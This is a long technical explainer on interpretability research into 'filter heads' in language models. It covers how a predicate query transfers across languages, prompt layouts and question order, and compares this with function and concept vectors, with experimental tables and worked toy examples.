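The five scores on the diagonal, where both prompts are in the same language, average 0.807. The twenty scores for transfers between languages average 0.813, so switching languages does not measurably lower the score. Scores range from 0.760 (French to English) to 0.852 (English to Thai), but 25 scores based on 512 pairs each would vary nearly this much by chance alone. French is slightly weaker than the other languages as a source. Nothing suggests that transfer works better between related languages.

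A model with a separate filtering mechanism for each language would have failed this test. Shared spelling can't explain the result. English, French and Spanish have many similar words, but Hindi and Thai use different scripts. Some of the Hindi and Thai items are borrowed English words, such as "tennis ball" and "cello", but their tokens differ from the English ones.

The scoring compares only the items in the destination list, so a transfer from English to French succeeds if the right French word has a higher logit than the other French words, even if an English word has a higher logit than all of them. The table therefore shows that the criterion transfers between languages, but not that the patched model would still answer in the right one. It also covers only object types, so it doesn't show whether "is from China" transfers as easily between Thai and Spanish. That can't be assumed,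 because the nationality transfer is already much weaker in English.

### What languages share and what they don't

The researchers had reason to expect this result. They cite *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), in which Dumas, Wendler and colleagues used activation patching and reported language-independent representations of concepts. They also cite work by Feucht and colleagues on concept induction heads, which copy whole words or concepts. Both studies concern how models represent what a thing is. A predicate is a criterion for choosing among things, so the filter heads add a different kind of content to what models share across languages.

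Other research suggests that a model's internal processing becomes more language-specific when it produces text. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) measured how much individual attention heads contribute to translation in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B, across 56 pairs of source and target languages. Largely the same heads mattered for every pair, although Hebrew and Hindi diverged more from the rest. In every pair, the strongest head had roughly a hundred times the effect of a typical one. Its effect was largest for translation into Spanish, German and French and smallest for Hindi and Hebrew.

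In Gemma's filtering results, by contrast, Hindi is no harder than the other languages. Transfers into Hindi average 0.816, and transfers into English average 0.800. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but the difference between the tasks could explain the contrast. To translate into Hindi, a model has to produce Hindi words, whereas to pick the animal from a Hindi list, it only has to choose among words already in the prompt.

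Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Latent Reasoning and Target Language Generation*, made a similar distinction within a single set of models, drawn from the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. They found that several languages often share *retrieval heads*, which fetch information from the prompt. When the answer had to be in a different language from the prompt, a separate group of heads governed the switch to the output language. This second group mattered more for reasoning in which the model writes out its steps. Filter heads resemble the retrieval heads, since they also pick something out of the prompt.

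The sharing also seems to occur mainly in the middle layers. In a thesis on two models, Olmo and Aya, Ramos Fernandez trained simple classifiers (*probes*) to read from the models' internal vectors whether one sentence follows from another. Probes trained in one language worked best on another in the middle layers, which is also where filter heads cluster in Llama-70B. English, Spanish and Dutch resembled each other more than any of them resembled Japanese. A probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, so this is weaker evidence than patching. The results are still a reason not to assume that a language missing from the Gemma table would do as well as the five in it.

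### Four models from two families

Sen Sharma and colleagues found filter heads in all four models they examined: two Llama models from Meta, with about 70 and 8 billion parameters, and two Gemma models, with 27 and 9 billion. In each model, they located the heads using object questions, then tested them on the other subjects. The nationality and landmark scores below are those with the reminder.

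| The question asks about | Llama-70B | Llama-8B | Gemma-27B | Gemma-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object type | 0.863 | 0.826 | 0.824 | 0.856 |
| Profession | 0.836 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.828 |
| Nationality (with reminder) | 0.625 | 0.525 | 0.404 | 0.387 |
| Country of a landmark (with reminder) | 0.670 | 0.492 | 0.455 | 0.492 |

In all four columns, objects and professions transfer well, and countries transfer much less well. Rhyme fails in Gemma-27B, as it does in Llama-70B. Gemma-27B scores 0.018 on rhyme without a reminder and 0.037 with one. Without the reminder, it scores 0.305 on nationality and 0.410 on landmarks. The reminder raises both scores, though it adds only 4.5 points for landmarks.

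The researchers suggest that the predicate becomes more abstract and portable as models grow. They base this mainly on transfers between tasks, which were slightly weaker in the two smaller models. They suspect that a small model has to use each head for several functions, so its queries mix the predicate with other information. The table above supports the suggested effect of size only for Llama, where the larger model scores higher in every row. The smaller Gemma model scores higher than the larger one in three of the four rows. On nationality, Llama-8B scores 12 points higher than Gemma-27B, so the difference between families seems to matter at least as much as size.

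The scores also do not simply reflect what the models know. Gemma-9B answers more of the nationality questions correctly than Llama-8B (96.78% compared with 94.04%), but the transfer works in fewer pairs (198 of 512 compared with 269 of 512). In most of these pairs, replacing the queries of Gemma-9B's 42 filter heads does not redirect the choice as intended, even though the model normally answers correctly.

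Part of the variation could come from the method. The researchers searched for the best sparsity penalty in Llama-70B and used the result, $\lambda = 0.02$, for every model. A value tuned to Gemma might have selected a better set of heads and produced higher scores. The number of heads is uncertain for the same reason, and the paper gives both 39 and 47 for Llama-8B. Logit changes also don't help in comparing models. On professions, the logit rose more in Gemma-27B (9.10) than in Llama-70B (7.33), but Gemma-27B had the lower score (0.770 compared with 0.836).

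### Convergence, or a shared design?

Sen Sharma and colleagues compare the appearance of filter heads in four models to convergent evolution, such as vertebrates and octopuses independently evolving similar eyes. They infer that some computational patterns arise from the demands of the task rather than the constraints of the architecture. If they are right, something like filter heads should appear in any system that becomes good at choosing from lists.

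The four models have much in common. They come from two developers, so they are closer to two independent cases than four. All of them are transformers that learned to predict text, and their attention heads match queries to keys by design, so they don't have to develop a filter from scratch. The researchers remark that filter heads use attention much as its designers might have envisioned, which is a reason to attribute much of the shared mechanism to the architecture.

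Networks of the same kind can also learn different algorithms for the same operation, as Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). Sen Sharma and colleagues cite this result and accept that language models from other families may filter without any such heads. The result is compatible with the convergence found in these cases, but it shows that convergence is not guaranteed, so each new family needs its own test.

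In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues studied a related mechanism, retrieval heads, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to extract facts from the annual reports that American companies file with the securities regulator. For each of eight tasks, the researchers ranked the heads, switched off the top ones and measured the damage on all eight. Within each model, heads found with one task were usually important for the others. But switching off the heads found with a given task did not do consistent damage from one model to the next. The sharing of heads between tasks in one model is therefore poor evidence that another model organises the same work in the same way.

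Evidence for filter heads beyond Llama and Gemma includes Lee and colleagues' finding that queries and keys are organised by category in Qwen 3-4B. This extends part of the mechanism to a third family and a smaller model, but they measured where attention went, not which answer the model gave. All of these models are also transformers. To separate the demands of the task from the influence of the architecture, researchers would have to test a language model without attention heads, such as Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward from token to token. Mamba could not contain filter heads, so the case for convergence would be much stronger if it also represented "is a fruit" as a vector that researchers could move from one list to another.

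## Does it hold when the prompt is laid out differently?

In the language tests, the layout of the prompt stayed the same: a line of options, then a question. But a list can also take the form of bullets, a table or a block of data. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried one alternative, in which each item has its own line and begins with an asterisk. These are the causality scores for Gemma-27B when Sen Sharma and colleagues patched queries within and between the two layouts:

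| From \ To | Single line | Bulleted |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | 0.824 | 0.805 |
| Bulleted | 0.826 | 0.799 |

The two transfers that change the layout average 0.816, compared with 0.812 for the two that keep it. Even the largest gap in the table, 2.7 points, could easily be due to chance. The researchers report that the predicate also carries over to a different layout in Llama-70B.

This is a fairly easy test. In both layouts the question follows the list and the model forms its query at the same final tokens, so the layout can affect the query only through the information those tokens receive from the list. It can affect the keys more directly, since "Van" now follows an asterisk instead of a comma, but the word is the same and the model can still retrieve its meaning.

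### Tables, JSON and code

Sen Sharma and colleagues did not test tables, code or JSON, a text format for data that labels every value with the name of its field. Tables could be harder for filter heads than bullets. When the items are household objects, the model supplies the relevant fact from memory. In a table, the fact may be in a different cell from the answer:

```
| name | country | job   |
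| Lund | Chile   | nurse |
| Okoh | Ghana   | pilot |
```

Suppose a table lists names before countries, and the question is who comes from Chile. The causal mask prevents the vector at "Lund" from including information about "Chile", which comes later in the row. A filter head could match its query to the "Chile" cell or to the end of the row, but the model would then need another step to retrieve the name. If the country column came first, the vector at "Lund" could include the country. A predicate taken from an ordinary list might therefore work in one column order and fail in the other.

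*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect a similar selection step when models read tables. The study tested 16 models on 2,000 questions and statements about tables. Early layers spread their attention over the whole table, and middle layers concentrated it on a few cells. When asked which nation won the most gold medals, Llama-3.1-8B attended mainly to the "China" cell and the "Gold" column header. The concentration was greatest around layers 10 to 15 of 32, which is similar in relative depth to the strongest filter heads in Llama-70B.

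To test whether the attention matters, Wang and colleagues blocked all attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking it in either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. In Llama-type models, blocking it in the last quarter had little effect on accuracy. This shows that the models need to read the table before the late layers, but it doesn't separate selecting a cell from the reading that must come first. Attention also matched the answers only loosely. In 200 lookup questions, the cells with the most attention in layers 10 to 15 corresponded to Llama's answer 53% of the time.

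Table format also matters. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) compares how models attend to the same tables in JSON, LaTeX and Markdown. LaTeX and Markdown, which give each column name only once, produced similar attention statistics. With JSON, models attended more to the table and were better at looking up values, but worse on questions that require an ordered computation over several rows. In *ViTaB-A* (2026), models often answered correctly from tables in text form but had trouble identifying the cell that supported the answer, particularly in JSON.

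None of these three studies transfers a criterion from one format to another. They make it plausible that models do something like filtering in tables, but not that the "is a fruit" query from a bulleted list would work in a table.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

The main evidence against a single format-independent mechanism comes from a different kind of task, in which the prompt shows a relation through examples. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models on seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. They presented each relation in three formats. The first is an open-ended English prompt that gives five word pairs, such as "resistant" and "susceptible", and then the first word of a new pair for the model to complete. The second does the same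 in French or Spanish. The third is multiple choice in English, with three solved questions and a fourth that ends in an opening bracket, where the model should give the letter of its answer.

The researchers selected attention heads in two ways. The first uses activation patching, but on the heads' outputs instead of their queries. An intact prompt might pair "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then ask about "clean". A corrupted version pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", so that the examples no longer show any relation. The researchers ran the corrupted prompt and replaced one head's output at the last token with its average output from intact antonym prompts. The resulting rise in the probability of "dirty" is the head's causal effect. They averaged this effect over relations and formats, ranked the heads, and added up the outputs of the top $K$ to get a *function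 vector*:

$$\text{FV} = \sum_{(\ell, j)\, \in\, \text{top } K \text{ by causal effect}} a^{\ell j}$$

The second method, *representational similarity analysis*, comes from neuroscience and ignores the answer altogether. The researchers recorded each head's output for 1,050 prompts, 50 for each combination of relation and format. For every pair of prompts, about 550,000 in all, they computed the cosine similarity of the two outputs:

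$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A head that represented only the relation would produce high similarities for all pairs of prompts with the same relation and low similarities for all other pairs, whatever their formats. Each head's score is the rank correlation between its actual similarities and this ideal pattern. A *concept vector* is the sum of the outputs of the $K$ highest-scoring heads.

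If the format-independent heads were also the ones that produce the answers, the two rankings would have the same heads at the top. They have almost none in common:

| Model | $K=5$ | $K=10$ | $K=20$ | $K=50$ | $K=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

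The separation is clearest at the top of the rankings, where the causal effects are also largest. Further down, the two sets overlap more than they would by chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two sets of 100 heads share 28, while two random sets of 100 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about 10. In Llama 3.1 70B, they share 6, compared with about 2 by chance. So "largely distinct" fairly describes the strongest heads, but the two properties aren't completely unrelated.

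The vectors themselves also differ by format. In Llama 3.1 70B, a relation's function vector from open-ended prompts was nearly orthogonal to its function vector from multiple-choice prompts. Function vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90, largely regardless of the relation. Concept vectors grouped by relation across formats but still showed a weaker effect of question type, with an average similarity of 0.55 within each type. Function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice prompts called for a word instead of a letter, so the letter alone can't explain the difference.

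### What a low cosine similarity can hide

Near-orthogonal vectors may still have something important in common. Suppose a function vector has four entries, which stand for open-ended format, multiple-choice format, antonym and past tense:

| Prompt | Function vector |
|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended | $(3, 0, 1, 0)$ |
| Past tense, open-ended | $(3, 0, 0, 1)$ |
| Antonym, multiple choice | $(0, 3, 1, 0)$ |

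Each vector has length $\sqrt{10}$. The cosine similarity is $9/10 = 0.90$ between the two open-ended vectors and $1/10 = 0.10$ between the two antonym vectors. These figures resemble the real ones, even though "antonym" has exactly the same code in both formats in the toy example. The antonym cosine is low because format makes up most of each vector.

Opiełka and colleagues argue that if function vectors contained a shared code for the relation, cosine similarity should detect it. The toy example shows that this is true only if the code makes up a large enough share of the vector. They also tested only the three heads that ranked in the top ten for every format, and the outputs were still nearly orthogonal between question types. But a large format component could hide a shared code there too. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would be a more sensitive test.

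Opiełka and colleagues' own patching experiment shows that such outputs can work in another format. They took each head's average output from intact prompts in one format and patched it into corrupted prompts in another. These are the largest average effects of any single head in Llama 3.1 70B, as changes in the probability of the right answer:

| From \ To | Open-ended English | Open-ended French | Multiple choice |
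|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | – | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Open-ended French | 0.41 | – | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice | 0.23 | 0.12 | – |

An output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right English word in another format by 23 percentage points, even though function vectors from the two formats are nearly orthogonal. The reverse transfer hardly worked. The comparison covers only transfers between formats, so it can't show whether the reverse transfer did so little because the format changed or because no single head can repair a corrupted multiple-choice prompt. In each of the six transfers, at least one of the five strongest heads was among the top five for function vectors, and none were among the top five for concept vectors.

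A larger experiment also found that cosine similarity is a poor guide to transfer. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks and tested 4,032 transfers between templates in six models. One template asks for the opposite of a word in a sentence, while some resemble code, such as `antonym(X) =`. Nadaf built each vector by subtracting the average residual stream without examples from the average with examples. Opiełka and colleagues instead summed the outputs of selected heads, though both kinds of vector are called "function vectors".

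Accuracy usually fell little when the template changed. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, it fell by less than 0.10 for plurals, antonyms and past tenses. The largest drop was 0.176, for translation into Spanish. After Nadaf accounted for the task, a vector's cosine similarity to the destination template's vector explained at most an additional 1.1% of the variation in success. He also cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all induced the same behaviour in a model.

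Nadaf's transfers are less demanding than they may appear, because every template contains a keyword such as "antonym". The destination prompt already names the task, and the vector only has to help the model do it. Nadaf also reports the best accuracy over all layers and strengths of the vector, which makes success more likely. None of the templates is multiple choice, the format in which Opiełka and colleagues found the sharpest differences.

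### The opposite of "salty"

To compare the two kinds of vector by their effects, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts. Each one mixes three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, with two translations from English to French, then gives a new word. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B normally starts the French translation, "salé", with a probability of 49%, and "sweet" gets only 2%. The researchers added an antonym vector to the residual stream at the last token, ten times as strong as the original sum of head outputs. These were the tokens whose probability rose most:

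| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

"Su" is the start of "sucré", French for "sugary", and the next largest rise was for "dou", the start of "doux". The function vector from French prompts thus carried both the antonym relation and the French language. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly made the model open a bracket, as if about to give a letter. The concept vector promoted the English antonym every time.

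This is one query for one relation, and the researchers used antonym prompts to choose the strength of the vectors and the number of heads. Across relations, function vectors from matching prompts had larger effects than concept vectors, but the effects of concept vectors were more consistent when the format changed. This advantage in consistency was greater for multiple choice than for French.

A test in Spanish is better evidence that concept vectors represent a relation independently of language. The researchers took concept vectors from English antonym prompts and added them to ambiguous prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with translations into English. For "vivo" ("alive"), the right continuation was "muerto" ("dead"). The vectors promoted Spanish antonyms rather than English ones, so they apparently strengthened the antonym task while the prompt determined the language.

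Adding a concept vector to a prompt without examples had little effect. The "salty" prompt, by contrast, already contains three antonym pairs, so the vector only has to strengthen a relation that competes with translation. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, whereas concept vectors can only adjust one that is already present.

They offer two hypotheses for how the heads are related. In the first, the concept-vector heads detect the relation and the function-vector heads carry it out. Other researchers have found a similar division, in which some internal features are active whenever a text mentions capital cities and others just before the model names one. In the second, the concept-vector heads are a backup circuit that does not interact with the function-vector heads and contributes little in ordinary use. The two sets of heads lie in similar layers,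 which fits two mechanisms working in parallel better than a long chain from detection to execution.

Switching heads off could help distinguish the hypotheses. If detection feeds execution, switching off the concept-vector heads should change what the function-vector heads produce. If the concept-vector heads are a backup, they should matter mainly when the function-vector heads are off. The existing patching results can't settle this because the researchers patched heads one at a time and could have missed heads that matter only in combination.

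### Instructions and examples

A prompt can also state a task in words, as every filtering prompt does. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", with examples of countries and capitals. Some of their roughly 50 tasks involve picking a fruit or an animal from a short list.

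The original method for finding function vectors corrupts the examples, which is impossible when a prompt has only an instruction. Davidson and colleagues replaced the instruction with uninformative text: random tokens, a Wikipedia fragment or an instruction for another task. They then looked for heads whose average output under the real instruction restored the right answer. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts with neither examples nor instructions from under 20% to over 50%.

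But the strongest heads for instructions were mostly different from the strongest heads for examples. The top 20 for each had 7 heads in common in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, both before and after the models' training to follow instructions. Random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average, so instructions and examples clearly share some machinery.

Davidson and colleagues also measured how much each set of heads helps with the other kind of prompt. These are the average effects in the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, as changes in the probability of the right answer:

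| Heads found with | Effect with examples | Effect with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
| Instructions | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

Davidson and colleagues emphasise that the instruction heads have a larger effect with examples (0.0037) than the example heads have with instructions (0.0019). However, the strongest effects are larger with examples whichever heads are used. The instruction heads have 25% of the effect that the example heads have with examples, and the example heads have 28% of the effect that the instruction heads have with instructions. By that measure the asymmetry disappears in this model, and it reverses in the other three models with these figures. Davidson and colleagues also have separate evidence for the asymmetry, because vectors built from instruction heads and example prompts mostly lost less accuracy than vectors built from example heads and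 instruction prompts.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they contain different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues didn't find a common representation, but they acknowledge that their method could have missed one.

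Sen Sharma and colleagues always state the criterion in words, so their work on filter heads doesn't show what happens when the model has to infer it from examples. For instance, a prompt could show three lists with the fruit picked out of each, then give a fourth list. The model would probably pick the fruit, but it might not form the same "is a fruit" query, or it might use different heads to form it.

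### Multiple choice

Multiple choice adds a step to selection, because the model has to convert the right item into its letter. Researchers studied this step before anyone described filter heads. According to Sen Sharma and colleagues, Lieberum, Rahtz and others (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, 2023) found heads in DeepMind's Chinchilla model that attend to the letter of the correct option. They showed that these "correct label" heads encode the option's order ID. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and others (*Answer, Assemble, Ace*, 2025) found that attention in the middle layers promotes the answer letters.

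An order ID is useful here because it records the answer's position, such as second, so the model can find the matching letter without repeating the selection. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested whether filter heads supply this information. They wrote pairs of multiple-choice prompts that had the same items but differed in item order, letters and question. Then they copied the outputs of the 79 filter heads, not their queries, from one prompt to the other.

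Suppose the answer to the source prompt is "Peach", its second item, and the destination prompt lists "Lamp" second and "Peach" fourth. The patch raised the logits of both the source answer ("Peach") and the item now in its old position ("Lamp"). It also raised the logits of those items' letters in the destination prompt. The heads therefore seem to write both what the selected item is and where it was, and later layers can look up the corresponding letter in the destination prompt.

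The researchers call this result somewhat inconclusive. The copied outputs of earlier filter heads may have included the source question's predicate, which later filter heads then applied to the list. In that case "Peach" would gain even if the heads wrote only positions.

### Queries and outputs

The queries of filter heads are portable, while function vectors are tied to a format. These findings are compatible because they concern different parts of an attention head. A query affects only where a head reads, so it can encode "is a fruit" without encoding whether the answer should be a word or a letter, in English or in French. That information comes from the destination prompt through the rest of the model, which the researchers leave unchanged. Concept vectors seem to work the same way in the Spanish test.

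A function vector, by contrast, is added directly to the residual stream, so anything it contains about brackets or French can affect the answer. The strength of the intervention may also matter. Opiełka and colleagues multiplied their vectors by ten, which would amplify any format component along with everything else. When they patched in a single head's output at its normal strength, an output taken from a multiple-choice prompt did help the model find the right word in a prompt whose other examples all had words as answers.

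This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies compares the queries and outputs of the same heads across the same formats. The format changes also differ in size. Replacing commas with bullets alters a prompt much less than replacing an open question with lettered options, though the filter heads also work on lists with lettered options. The filter heads' outputs can also promote letters that belong to the destination prompt, so outputs do not always carry the source prompt's format.

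The signals that direct attention can also depend on the template. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examines an attention head in GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model. The head copies a name from earlier in a sentence, and it has this role whichever of two people the sentence mentions first. The signals that guide its attention differ between the two word orders, with a cosine similarity that is negative at the attending token and close to zero at the token it attends to. This shows that a head can perform the same function in two templates without receiving the same input in both, although a low cosine doesn't prove that the signals couldn't be exchanged.

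## What changes when the question comes before the list?

In every transfer described so far, the question came after the list. Moving it to the front hardly affects accuracy, which is unchanged in Llama-70B and shifts by at most 1.07 points in the three other models that Sen Sharma and colleagues tested. But when both prompts put the question first, copying the filter heads' queries from one to the other rarely has the intended effect. In Gemma-27B it works in about 28 of 512 pairs, compared with 422 when both questions come last.

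### What the order makes possible

Because of the causal mask, the vector at "Peach" can include the result of comparing a peach with the question only if the question comes first. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model then makes this comparison as it reads each item and stores the result at the item's tokens as a *match flag*, which they call *is_match*. At the last token, the model only has to find the item that has the flag.

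| | Question after the list | Question before the list |
|---|---|---|
| The vector at "Peach" can include | what a peach is | what a peach is, and whether it fits the question |
| The last token can look for | an item that fits "is a fruit" | an item with a match flag |

These correspond to the lazy and eager versions of the Python program.

Putting the question first allows eager evaluation, but the model could still leave all the comparisons to the last token. Language models don't always do work as early as they could. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tests models on texts that describe what several boxes contain, then change the contents, then ask about one box. A model could update its record of a box at each change, but the researchers found no such updates. CodeLlama-13B instead seemed to process all the changes in parallel at the last token. The researchers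 used linear probes, which can miss information that a model stores in another form, but the result is still a reason to test for eager evaluation rather than assume it.

### Does the query fail, or does it stop mattering?

The transfer between two question-before prompts could fail for either of two reasons. The query from the source prompt might not contain the predicate, or the destination prompt might settle its answer in a way that doesn't depend on the query. Transfers between the two orders help to separate these. Here are Gemma-27B's causality scores:

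| From \ To | Question after | Question before |
|---|---|---|
| Question after | 0.824 | 0.412 |
| Question before | 0.190 | 0.055 |

In the top row, the queries come from question-after prompts, so they are known to work. Moving them into a question-before prompt halves the score, so something in that prompt must make them less effective. In the left column, the destination is a question-after prompt, where good queries are known to work. The score drops by more than three quarters when the queries come from question-before prompts, so those queries must be worse.

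Both explanations are therefore partly right, and in Gemma the weaker query accounts for more of the loss. If the two losses were independent, the score when they occur together would be about half of 0.190, or 0.095. The actual score is a little lower, at 0.055. This check is rough because the causality score misses small effects.

Llama-70B's queries are less affected. Queries taken from question-before prompts still score 0.398 in question-after prompts, nearly half the usual 0.863. So the model carries some of the predicate to the last token even when it could evaluate each item as it reads the list.

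Sen Sharma and colleagues chose the heads using question-after prompts, so other heads may carry the predicate when the question comes first. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because their coarser experiment copies the whole residual stream at the last two tokens, which replaces the input to every later head there. On question-before prompts, copying it at the middle layers of Llama-70B raised the logit of the item that fits the source question, but never above that of the destination prompt's normal answer. With the question last, the item's logit usually did exceed that of the normal answer. A new search for heads, trained on question-before prompts, would still be worthwhile.

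### How a flag could outweigh the predicate

A query can contain the predicate and still fail to transfer. For example, suppose the toy head from earlier has a third entry that stands for "matches the question", and a destination prompt asks for a fruit before listing a peach, a scooter and a watch. The peach's key is $(3,0,3)$, the scooter's is $(0,3,0)$ and the watch's is $(0,0,0)$. If the question came last, the third entry would be 0 for every item, and the peach's key would be $(3,0,0)$.

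The source prompt asks for a vehicle. Suppose its query is $(0,2,0)$ if the question comes last. If the question comes first, the query is $(0,1,2)$, which looks partly for vehicles but mostly for flagged items. With this last query, the flagged peach has a dot product of $2 \times 3 = 6$, and the scooter has only $1 \times 3 = 3$. Dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ and applying softmax gives these shares of attention for the scooter, the item a successful transfer should select:

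| From \ To | Question after | Question before |
|---|---|---|
| Question after, $(0,2,0)$ | 94% | 94% |
| Question before, $(0,1,2)$ | 74% | 15% |

The query $(0,1,2)$ contains "is a vehicle", and it selects the scooter when nothing has a flag. It fails only when a peach is flagged, because the flag part of the query is the same for every question and the destination's flags are still in place. The toy differs from Gemma in the top right cell, where Gemma's score drops by half. Other heads that respond to the flag, whose queries nobody patched, could account for this difference.

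The numbers are invented, and Sen Sharma and colleagues did not establish that filter heads read the flags. But the example shows why a score near zero between two prompts that put the question before the list is not evidence that the query is empty.

### Removing the flag

If the model relies on flags, erasing them should hurt its performance only when the question comes first. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues took each item in a list, such as "Peach", and ran the model on neutral text that contained the item's name but no question about it. They saved the vectors at the name's tokens in every layer and used them to overwrite the item's vectors in the list. The new vectors still contained what a peach is, but not whether it matched the question.

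On 512 object-type prompts, accuracy after overwriting every item was 46.09% with the question first and 96.06% with the question last. The question-last prompts serve as a control because their items carry no flag that overwriting could remove. Overwriting lowered accuracy on them by only about four points, so general damage from the procedure can't explain the much larger drop when the question came first.

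The second figure also supports the account of lazy filtering. The model can take the meaning of each item from unrelated text and apply the question afterwards, so it doesn't need to read the items as part of a list. This may not hold for every kind of predicate. For nationalities, a reminder before the list improved the transfer, which suggests that context affects how readily the model can use some facts.

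Removing the information doesn't by itself prove that it was a flag. A question about fruit might instead strengthen the model's representation of each fruit's "fruit" association, as the reminder seemed to do for nationalities. Neutral vectors would lack that boost as well as any flag, and the weaker query in a question-before prompt might then fail to select the peach. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment in which they predict different answers.

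### Planting the flag on a monkey

Sen Sharma and colleagues' most decisive experiment gives the flag to an item that the question doesn't ask for. They illustrate it with the list "Watch, Peach, Truck, Monkey, Knife". Suppose the destination prompt asks for the vehicle before giving this list. The source prompt has the same list but asks for the fruit.

1. The researcher runs a third prompt, which asks for an animal, and saves the vectors at "Monkey" in every layer. In this run the monkey is the match.
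2. For each of the other four items, she runs a prompt whose question the item does not satisfy. The vectors at "Truck", for example, could come from a prompt that asks for furniture.
3. She runs the destination prompt with all five items overwritten by these saved vectors. Now only "Monkey" should have a flag.
4. In the same run, she overwrites the vectors at the last two tokens, in a single layer, with those from the source prompt. She repeats the run for each layer.

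"Truck" would mean the destination's question still determines the answer. "Peach" would mean the last tokens carried over either the fruit predicate or a finished answer. Neither question asks for an animal, so "Monkey" would mean the model follows the flag.

In this design, replacing the last two tokens' vectors in early to middle layers made Llama-70B consistently choose the item in the monkey's position. In late layers, copying those vectors only transfers the source prompt's decision. When the question came last, inserting the flag made almost no difference. The researchers repeated the experiment in Gemma-27B and report mostly similar results.

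The result from the early layers is the most informative. Copying the last tokens there has little effect by itself, since without the planted flag the model still gives the destination's normal answer. With the flag, the model answers "Monkey" even though the prompt in effect still asks for a vehicle and the list contains a truck. A stronger "animal" association can't explain this, because it wouldn't make "Monkey" a better answer to a question about vehicles. The vectors at "Monkey" must contain something that makes the model favour it whatever the prompt asks.

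Sen Sharma and colleagues report this result as average logits, not as a success rate, so it isn't directly comparable to the scores for the filter heads. But it shows that the items' vectors can override the question when the question comes first.

### What the flag might look like

The experiment moved an item's vectors in all 80 layers at once, which is far more than a 128-entry query, so it doesn't show what form the flag takes. The model might use the same direction in the residual stream for "match", whatever the question. It might instead use a different code for each category, such as "an animal, as requested", which later layers convert into an answer. The flag could also vary in strength, with a tomato getting a weaker one than a peach when the question asks for fruit.

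One could look for a common direction by averaging the vectors at "Peach" over questions it matches and subtracting the average over questions it doesn't, which would remove most of what is specific to peaches. If adding that difference to "Monkey" made the model choose the monkey, and the same difference also worked for professions and in Thai, the model would have a general flag. The eager route would then also be reusable, like the filter heads' predicate. So far the evidence for flags covers only object types, so it doesn't show whether they carry over between subjects or languages.

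It is also unclear where the model stores the relevant information. The removal experiment overwrote only the items' own tokens, but when the question comes first, the comma after "Peach" can also carry information about both the question and the peach. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives a reason to look beyond the items' own tokens. It exchanged middle-layer vectors between versions of a model from before and after additional training. Even when the question preceded the text, the text's own tokens did not explain the whole difference between the versions, because tokens before, within and after the text contributed jointly. That experiment concerned a difference between two versions of a model, not a predicate, but information about list items could be spread across several places in the same way.

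This bears on the accuracy that remains after the removal. In a list of five, guessing would be right 20% of the time, far below 46.09%. If the model either found the answer by some other means or guessed, it must have found it in about a third of cases:

$$p + (1-p)\times 0.2 = 0.46 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.33$$

The remaining accuracy may come from the filter heads, which still carry some of the predicate when the question comes first, or from copies of the flag on commas. It may also overstate how much the model normally uses other routes, because models can compensate for damage. Removing the flags and switching off the filter heads in the same run would help to distinguish these possibilities. If accuracy then fell to chance, the two routes together would account for the model's accuracy; otherwise, there would have to be a third source, such as the commas.

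### Question-first multiple choice

Multiple-choice tests usually put the question first, so they are another place to look for flags. *Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2024) studied this format in 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the middle layers, it found *select-and-copy heads*, which pick out an option and pass on information about it. For each head, the paper computed the dot product of the query at the last token with the key at the line break after each option. The option with the highest result is that head's choice.

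On HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, the best single head beat the model's own accuracy without worked examples by up to 27.4 points. Setting the outputs of select-and-copy heads to zero reduced accuracy almost to chance, so the models depend on these heads.

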